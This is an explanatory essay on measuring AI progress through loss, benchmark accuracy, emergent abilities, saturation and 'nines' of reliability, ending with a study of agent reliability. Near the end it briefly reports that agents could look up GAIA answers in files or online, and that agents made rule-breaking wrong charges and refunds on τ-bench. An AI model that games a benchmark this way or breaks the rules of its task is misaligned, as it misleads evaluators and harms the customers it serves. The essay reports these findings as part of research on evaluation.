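Several things could support Toby Ord's suspicion of a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to test on. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it generally divides the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it should compared with GPT-4, and the chart would understate progress before 2026. This could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but it could not produce the steep fall within 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

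Ord makes a more specific criticism, which Ivanov (2026) links to in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code, so a falling loss on code might partly reflect a change in training data. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and Ivanov concluded that the choice of text does not matter much.

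This is fairly reassuring about code as a type of text, but less so about OpenAI's chart, which is based on a small sample from a single codebase. Each of Ivanov's three mixtures combined three datasets, and the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong. A direct check would be to rerun the same 13 models on several kinds of fresh text and report the results in bits per byte.

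Even a clean measurement would not reveal the returns to compute, because the loss floor is unknown. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, but that would not solve this problem. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would cut the reducible loss by a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.46, which by Hoffmann's exponent corresponds to about six times the effective compute. If the floor were 0.6, the same fall would nearly halve the reducible loss, which corresponds to about 74 times as much. Both floors are invented and the exponent comes from other text, but the example shows that a fall of 0.15 reveals little by itself about how hard it was to achieve.

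### The same loss, different models

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. As oaoage explains, each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. A lower loss at one company might only mean that its programmers write more predictable code. Even the slopes need some care, because the same improvement in a model can produce a different slope on easier text with a lower loss floor.

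Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to Pachocki's proposal to use it as a limit on AI development, because developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. He also argues that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous and whose gains loss doesn't capture.

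The clearest illustration is GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss in oaoage's table of Kaplan's figures, although o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. If points on that index are the same size as points on Epoch's, where the frontier rises by about 16.6 points a year, the gap is nearly a year of progress. Equal losses would be expected if OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o's base model further training. OpenAI trained o1 to write out a chain of thought before answering, and according to overfeed.news the company says that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

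The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Ivanov estimated how much models improve at constant loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. A linear regression predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the log-loss of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.90. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at constant loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

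Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which is far from certain. Developers under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict. The sample is small and newer models tend to have lower losses, so the regression has limited power to separate the effect of date from that of loss. But even at the bottom of the interval, loss fails to capture a third of the progress. The date term covers whatever else improved over those 18 months, including later training and better use of output tokens.

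### What a drop in loss is worth

Pachocki links capabilities to particular losses. The mathematical results came at a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, where perplexity is close to 2. Scaling laws can forecast the loss, but not which capabilities will appear at it. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's vertical axis.

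Log-loss averages over tokens of very unequal importance. Suppose five tokens in a 1,000-token program decide whether it works, and a model gives the correct choice a probability of 10% at each of the five. It gets all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. Suppose the average loss then falls by 0.01, or 10 over the whole program. If the improvement is spread evenly, the probability of every token rises by about 1% of its former value, and the program still almost never works. If the improvement is concentrated on the five important tokens, the probability of each rises to 74%, and the model gets all five right 22% of the time.

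Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a stronger result of this kind. They studied how a decoder-only Transformer, the standard design for language models, copies a string of bits, assuming one common technical condition on how it represents position. If the model copies some indefinitely long string correctly and with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-loss on them approaches zero. This happens because the model responds almost identically to long inputs that differ very little. Given a long row of 0s ending in a single 1, it keeps writing 0s and gets the last bit wrong. The loss from that one error is bounded, so its average over $n$ bits approaches zero as $n$ grows. Training therefore gets almost no signal for correcting the mistake. Tests on a small purpose-built Transformer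 and on Google's Gemma 3 4B agreed with the theory, although the Gemma results were noisy.

Averaging is not the only cause. Log-loss rewards a model for being right and also for having suitable confidence, and the two can pull apart on a single prediction. In the simplified setting that Veličković and colleagues analyse, a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the probability $1-\gamma$. Its log-loss is

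$$-a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a log-loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident has a log-loss of 0.70, because log-loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Anyone choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model. At 99% confidence, the second model would need an accuracy above 89% to have the lower loss.

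The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen among large models. Veličković and colleagues also followed a model as it trained on another simple task, working out whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and traced the bad choices mainly to test data that differed from the training data. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the perceived performance of OpenAI's models in real use. A large fall in loss is good evidence that a base model has improved, but it does not show how large the improvement will be in anything a user would notice.

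## Benchmark accuracy and its S-shaped curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Its usual score is accuracy, the share that a model gets right. Log-loss improves with every small increase in the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but accuracy rises only when an answer goes from wrong to right. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while a model improves, then rise quickly.

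### Floors and ceilings

A score between 0 and 100% cannot rise at a constant rate against the logarithm of compute for long. If it rose ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, it would go from 0 to 100% in ten increases. The curve must therefore flatten at both ends and climb in between, forming an S shape. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen that fitted a logistic sigmoid, the standard curve of this shape, to scores on two benchmarks. These were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks.

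The ends are often not at 0 and 100%. Guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and a question with a wrong answer key costs points to a model that answers it correctly. If the floor is $g$, the ceiling is $h$ and a model's progress from one to the other is $q$, the observed score is

$$g + (h-g)\,q$$

If a benchmark's floor is 25% and its ceiling is 95%, a model that scores 60% has covered half the distance between them, and one that scores 88% has covered 90%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) correct for the floor in this way in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They estimate the floor by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ operations.

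### From loss to accuracy

The climb between the two ends follows from the loss, given a few assumptions. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out the argument for models of different sizes, and Fogelson and colleagues extended it to compute. If the log-loss on each token of the correct answer is $L$, the model gives that token a probability of $e^{-L}$. An answer of $T$ tokens is right only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

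$$(e^{-L})^T = e^{-LT}$$

The part of the loss above its floor follows a power law, so let $L = kC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-kTC^{-\alpha}}$$

This accuracy follows a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is S-shaped, rising quickly and leveling off slowly. The table below uses invented numbers for 20-token answers and assumes that loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

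| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 3.6 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 97.5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.0125 | 98.8% | 0.2 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00625 | 99.4% | 0.1 | 88% |
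| 10,000,000 | 0.003125 | 99.7% | 0.06 | 94% |

Successive tenfold increases in compute add about 2, 12, 23, 24, 17, 10 and 6 percentage points to accuracy. The smallest model gets two tokens in three right but almost never gets twenty right in a row. The curve is steepest where $LT = 1$, at an accuracy of 37%. Beyond that point, the loss still halves with each tenfold increase, but fewer failures remain to be removed. Plotted against raw compute instead of its logarithm, the same scores show diminishing returns at every accuracy above about 1%.

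A longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. Forty-token answers need half the loss for the same accuracy, so every score in the table appears one row later. The flat stretch at the start gets longer, and a researcher whose largest model is still on it sees no progress.

The climb could also be much slower than in the table. If halving the loss took 90 times the compute, as it does for general text, going from 2% to 78% would take almost eight orders of magnitude more compute instead of four. But the loss on a test's answers may fall faster than the loss on general text, and Krajewski and colleagues fit a separate exponent for each benchmark.

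The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not really true. It also assumes that the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, but a model that always picks the most likely token would usually do better. The formula explains the general shape of the curve better than it predicts any particular score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

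Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They collected dozens of examples and plotted performance on many of them against the logarithm of training compute. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³.

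A flat start to the curve can mislead people about what a design can do. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations and without the changes they had proposed.

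Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring method contributed to sudden jumps in performance. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that log-loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation, since sudden jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to get a long string of tokens right.

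Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps in accuracy come mainly from how answers are scored. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only an exactly correct answer counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with the number of parameters. The table above shows the same contrast. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, while accuracy barely changes until the third.

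Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. A model that is right 0.03% of the time will probably score zero on a thousand questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that an earlier list had marked as emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model's top choice is the correct option. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome.

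Schaeffer and colleagues used experiments with images to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs from CIFAR100, a standard collection. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted the photographs reconstructed with an error below a chosen threshold, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters, but showed a jump when scored on getting every character in a short sequence right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such models can have emergent abilities.

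Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve benchmarks. Scores on eight improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU, a Chinese exam set and school mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to improve. On MMLU and the Chinese exam set, the jump remained when Du and colleagues scored the models by the probability they gave to the correct option, a smooth measure.

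*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports repeated training runs of toy models and of partly reset language models, with only the random seed changed. Some runs learned a skill while others of the same size failed to, and the results often fell into two clusters even under continuous measures. A jump in a chart with one model per size may therefore be partly due to chance. Nobody can check this at the frontier because training many copies of a large model costs too much.

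A user may also need the whole answer to be correct. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, even if it is close to the right answer by edit distance. The third model in the table gets 18 of 20 tokens right on average but produces a correct answer only 14% of the time. Two further tenfold increases in compute raise that to 61%. The sudden improvement is real for users, though someone with access to the token probabilities could have predicted it.

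### Easy and hard questions in one score

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so gains on some can hide losses on others. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and compared 56 models using a smooth score. With more compute, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then better, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled among smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat until both turned upwards. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics, and small models tended to overlook the negation and choose the opposite answer.

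Even when accuracy on every question follows an S-curve, the slope of the total score depends on the mix of difficulties. Suppose the eight models in the table take a second test, with equal numbers of questions whose answers are 1, 5, 20, 80 and 320 tokens long. Their scores run from 16% to 81%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 to 10 points, so progress looks steady and log-linear. On the test with only 20-token answers, the same models' scores barely change at first, then rise quickly, then rise more slowly.

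Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the method behind Epoch AI's index, describe each benchmark by a difficulty $d$ and a slope $s$. A model of capability $c$ is expected to score

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 98% if the slope is 4. A high slope means the questions are similarly difficult, so a small gain in capability raises scores from near the bottom of the range to near the top. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, probably has a fairly narrow range of difficulty, since Epoch AI reports that most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour.

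### Forecasting a benchmark score

An S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning because many different curves fit that part almost equally well. Researchers therefore look for a measure that starts to change at lower compute. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI used models trained with up to a thousand times less compute to forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems.

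Later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable trend in the loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, worsened as the loss fell, changed direction or improved suddenly. The results also depended on which text was used to measure the loss. On one question-answering test, switching between web text and program code reversed which of two training datasets appeared to give better results at the same loss. But Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss and counted sudden, sigmoid-like improvements as irregular, so 39% may understate how many tasks an S-curve would fit.

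Krajewski and colleagues skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, using the law

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This is the formula derived above with $A = kT$, although they chose it because it fitted the data and offer no explanation for it. Predictions for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit were off by about 2 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on school mathematics. In a separate comparison, predicting accuracy directly was off by 1.5 points, while predicting the loss first and then the accuracy was off by 4.4 to 4.7, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

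These forecasts are useful for planning the next model, but 6.7-fold is less than one order of magnitude. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs within five points of chance when fitting the law, so it could not have predicted a climb that had not started. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar law to the success rate over repeated attempts and reports a comparatively large relative error for the biggest model, which is usually the one a developer wants to predict.

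Two papers from 2026 give some reason for optimism about predicting accuracy. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models with 14 to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve of accuracy against loss for each task, whether the training text was repeated or paraphrased. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses early results from a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. But a curve that holds within one family of small models may not hold for a model trained in another way. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have equal losses but different accuracy.

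### A slowing score on a nearly solved test

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and near the highest level that seems attainable. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the uncertainty of the scores, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, since they can distinguish smaller gaps.

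Scores near the top of a benchmark can rise slowly even while models are still improving, as SWE-bench Verified shows. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The gap between the best score and that ceiling shrank from 8.7 points to 2.7, a reduction of more than two thirds.

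Even this calculation is only approximate, because the ceiling is not fixed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes that described the required change. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts. Some of the six-point gain may therefore come from memory rather than better programming, so we cannot tell from the score whether progress in programming was slowing or speeding up.

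The problem would remain even if none of the questions were faulty. In the table of invented models, a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 78% to 88%. If a developer made that increase in one year and a hundredfold increase the next, its pace would double, since a hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps. But accuracy would rise by only 9 points in the second year, to 97%, compared with 10 points in the first, so progress would appear to slow slightly.

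The steep part of the curve can also make steady improvement look like a sudden acceleration. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of reasoning over long texts, on which earlier models had scored below 40%. A model family improving at a constant rate could produce the same jump if most of the questions were of similar difficulty.

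## Error rates and nines of reliability

A model that goes from 50% to 75% on a test gains 25 points, and one that goes from 98% to 99% gains one point, but both halve their error rate. The two gains are therefore equal when measured by the proportional reduction in errors, which may show steady progress where accuracy appears to have stalled.

### Nines and log-odds

The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate $\varepsilon$, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Halving the error rate adds 0.30 nines, whatever the initial error rate. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success $p$ to the chance of failure. Statisticians usually use natural logarithms for log-odds, but base 10 makes them easier to compare with nines.

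| Success rate | Failures in 10,000 attempts | Nines | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 0.004 | −2.00 |
| 2% | 9,800 | 0.009 | −1.69 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 98% | 200 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Log-odds equal nines plus $\log_{10} p$. This term is almost zero when success is nearly certain, so the two columns agree at the bottom of the table. At 50% success, the term is −0.30. Going from 50% to 75% adds 0.30 nines but 0.48 to the log-odds, because failures halve and successes also rise by half. The two measures differ greatly for very weak models. Doubling success from 1% to 2% adds almost nothing to the nines, but it adds as much to the log-odds as going from 98% to 99%.

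Log-odds also straighten the S-curve in Epoch AI's index, where the log-odds of a correct answer rise linearly with capability.

### What a nine costs in compute

Nines rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute whenever the error rate follows a power law. With a loss of $L$ on each of an answer's $T$ tokens, accuracy is about $e^{-LT}$, as the previous section derived. When $x$ is small, $e^{-x}$ is close to $1-x$, so if $L = kC^{-\alpha}$, the error rate is

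$$\varepsilon \approx LT = kT\,C^{-\alpha}$$

and therefore

$$\text{nines} \approx \alpha \log_{10} C - \log_{10}(kT)$$

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds $\alpha$ nines. Doubling the answer length $T$ subtracts 0.3 nines at every level of compute, so longer answers lower the line of nines against log compute without changing its slope.

Hoffmann's scaling law has an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.154, so halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$, or roughly 90, times the training compute, the factor Fogelson and colleagues give. Adding a nine means cutting errors tenfold, which takes $10^{1/\alpha}$, or about three million, times the compute. A developer that reached 99% with 10²⁶ operations would need about 3 × 10³² to reach 99.9%.

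Better hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets all increase effective compute. At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues assume, the leading developer's effective compute rises about elevenfold a year, so adding a nine of reliability takes that developer about six years. It would take a developer with a flat budget about eleven years.

These compute requirements are very sensitive to the exponent $\alpha$. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues gathered data from 1,058 papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), before large language models dominated the field. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, computation grew as roughly the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9), which makes $\alpha$ about 0.11.

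| Source of the exponent | $\alpha$ | Compute to halve errors | Compute for one more nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented table in the previous section | 0.301 | 10 times | 2,100 times |
| Hoffmann's law for text | 0.154 | 90 times | 3 million times |
| Thompson and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.111 | 512 times | 1 billion times |

The ImageNet figure counts operations in one pass through the network, not in training. A rougher estimate based on the training hardware gave an exponent of about 14. Thompson and colleagues also considered an exponential relationship plausible, in which case each added nine would not multiply the required compute by a constant factor.

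The derivation assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is already low. The approximation gives about 10.5% when the true error rate is 10%, but 100% when the true rate is 63%. The derivation also assumes that loss on the answer can keep falling towards zero. If loss levelled off at 0.0001 per token as models grew, 20-token answers would still be wrong 0.2% of the time, and reliability would level off at 2.7 nines.

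Hoffmann's exponent also describes pretraining on general text, but reinforcement learning on one kind of task might add a nine with much less compute. Krajewski and colleagues provide some direct support for the power law itself. They fitted it to the negative logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks, which nearly equals the error rate when accuracy is high. But their large models scored only about 93% on even the easiest of those benchmarks, so the fit provides little evidence about the second nine and none about the third.

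### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, calls this kind of progress a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but it took a long time.

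Karpathy estimated that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there. He was unsure of the number and gave no failure counts, so this is an experienced engineer's impression, not a measurement. It also relates nines to engineering effort, whereas the scaling law relates them to compute. If every nine takes the same work, the number of nines rises linearly with effort, but under the scaling law each additional nine multiplies the required compute by the same factor. Both could hold if compute grew exponentially while the engineers worked at a steady pace.

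Karpathy's claim means that recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms, is constant if capability is measured in nines but rises tenfold with each nine if it is measured in successful drives. Taking a car from 90% to 99% reliability prevents nine failures in every hundred drives. The same amount of work then takes it from 99% to 99.9%, which prevents only 0.9 failures per hundred.

Patel objected that much of the decade was spent on basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from a language model with almost no extra work. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still make many mistakes. He expects similarly gradual gains in reliability in production software, where one error can expose millions of people's personal data, but not in casual programming.

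A count of nines also needs a stated unit of attempt. Patel mentioned a figure of one mistake per 400,000 miles for human drivers, which is 5.6 nines per mile but 4.6 per ten-mile trip. For rare, independent errors, changing the unit shifts every system's score by the same amount, so the gap between a self-driving car and a human driver stays the same.

### When every failure costs

When a system runs unattended, its failures take effect before anyone can stop them. A firm that makes a million automatic payments a month would make 10,000 mistakes at 99% success, 1,000 at 99.9% and 100 at 99.99%. If every mistake costs the same to fix, the total cost is proportional to the error rate, so each additional nine saves only a tenth as much as the one before.

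Another firm might set a limit on mistakes and automate as many payments as it can within that limit. If it accepts 100 mistakes a month, it can automate 10,000 payments a month at 99% reliability, 100,000 at 99.9% and a million at 99.99%. Each added nine lets it automate ten times as many payments, so nines are a sensible scale for this firm.

Safety engineers also set tolerances in this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the SIL 4 engineering standard, which requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. It also cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

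In a review of capability metrics, METR notes that raising a success rate from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than raising it from 40% to 45%. Both changes prevent five failures per hundred attempts, so if all failures are equally harmful, the extra value must come from something other than the failures prevented. One source is that users can stop checking results at 100%, whereas at 45% they still have to check every one.

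Extra nines of reliability matter less when people review the work anyway. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became widely used despite their mistakes because programmers review the output. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might be a useful assistant if it succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise, but nobody should leave it unattended. When someone reviews the work, ordinary accuracy is a fairly good measure of usefulness, and the step from 98% to 99% is small.

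### Retrying instead of improving

A 1% success rate can be enough for discovery if attempts are easy to check, because only one has to succeed. If attempts are independent and the checker never errs, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 attempts do so 95% of the time. According to METR, OpenAI reported how its model's chance of solving Erdős's unit-distance problem in geometry varied with the compute the model used while working.

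METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If each attempt costs $1, raising the success rate from 1% to 2% halves the expected cost of a correct answer, from $100 to $50, while raising it from 98% to 99% saves about a cent. The logarithm of the success rate is therefore a better scale for tracking cost-of-pass than nines, which barely change with the first improvement.

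Retrying can also add nines with a much smaller increase in compute than training requires. If attempts fail independently with probability $\varepsilon$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $\varepsilon^k$, which multiplies the number of nines by $k$. A second attempt raises reliability from 90% to 99% and at most doubles the inference compute. Gaining that nine through training would take three million times the training compute under Hoffmann's exponent.

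Generating many attempts and keeping those that pass a checker only works if the checker rarely accepts wrong answers. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and its checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, 10,000 attempts yield 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones that pass. About half of the accepted answers are wrong, so the checker needs the nines of reliability that the model lacks. METR quotes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, common methods of choosing among the attempts stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

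Retrying also doesn't fix failures that repeat. Suppose two models both score 90%. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. A second attempt raises the first model's score to 99% but leaves the second's at 90%. But if a customer needs the same task done correctly five times in a row, the first model succeeds 59% of the time and the second 90%. The second model's failures are also easier to plan for, because the customer can give those tasks to a person.

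Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which slows the gains from retrying. AlphaCode, a programming system, went from solving close to 0% of problems to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, but needed a million attempts per problem to exceed 30%. If every problem had been equally hard, a million independent attempts would have solved almost all of them. Fogelson and colleagues cite an argument that the spread of difficulty explains why performance usually follows a power law in the number of attempts, whereas failures would fall exponentially if all questions were equally difficult.

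Additional attempts can help more when a model has had more training compute. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, and fell more steeply for models with more training compute. Their equation predicted pass rates outside the fitted range with an average error of about 2.8 percentage points.

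### Have agents become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times with the same instructions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, injected software faults and changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

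The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency, robustness, and predictability, which measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. One component of consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, and 0.36 if four succeed and one fails.

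Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes their results, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models. In it, the researchers suggest that the small gains in reliability might help explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually.

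The size of this lag depends on the scale. The agent with the lowest reliability score has an accuracy of 16.7%, and the one with the highest has 74.6%. Between them, accuracy rises by 58 percentage points and reliability by only 0.18. The lag is much smaller when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Robustness had little room to rise because it was already 0.92 for the lowest-ranked agent. Most of the gain in reliability came from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.84.

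Consistency scores can also be misleading when accuracy changes. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than all but four other agents, because it fails so regularly. An agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. A model that improves from very poor to mediocre can therefore become less consistent while succeeding more often on every task.

A comparison of recent models on GAIA gives firmer evidence because it depends only on the order of the scores, and rescaling can't turn a flat score into a rising one. Princeton researchers report that new models were noticeably more accurate, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. This result could still depend on how the researchers weighted the three parts of the reliability score, and they acknowledge that their choices are subjective.

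The researchers also corrected two problems after the first version. The original consistency formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so a task with four successes in five scored the same as one with three. Agents could also find some of GAIA's answers in a file or online, so the researchers blocked access to them.

The most accurate agent scores 0.85 for consistent outcomes. It would get this score if it succeeded four times out of five on 23% of tasks and either always succeeded or always failed on each of the rest. About three quarters of its failures would then be on tasks it always fails, where retrying would not help. Other patterns give the same score, so the published average is not enough to determine how much retrying could help.

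Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' estimates of their overall success rate had improved noticeably. On GAIA, however, newer agents were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some were worse. If an agent correctly estimates that it is right 80% of the time but can't identify its failures, the user still has to check everything. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations involved wrong charges and refunds, even among the newest models, although serious violations were rare.

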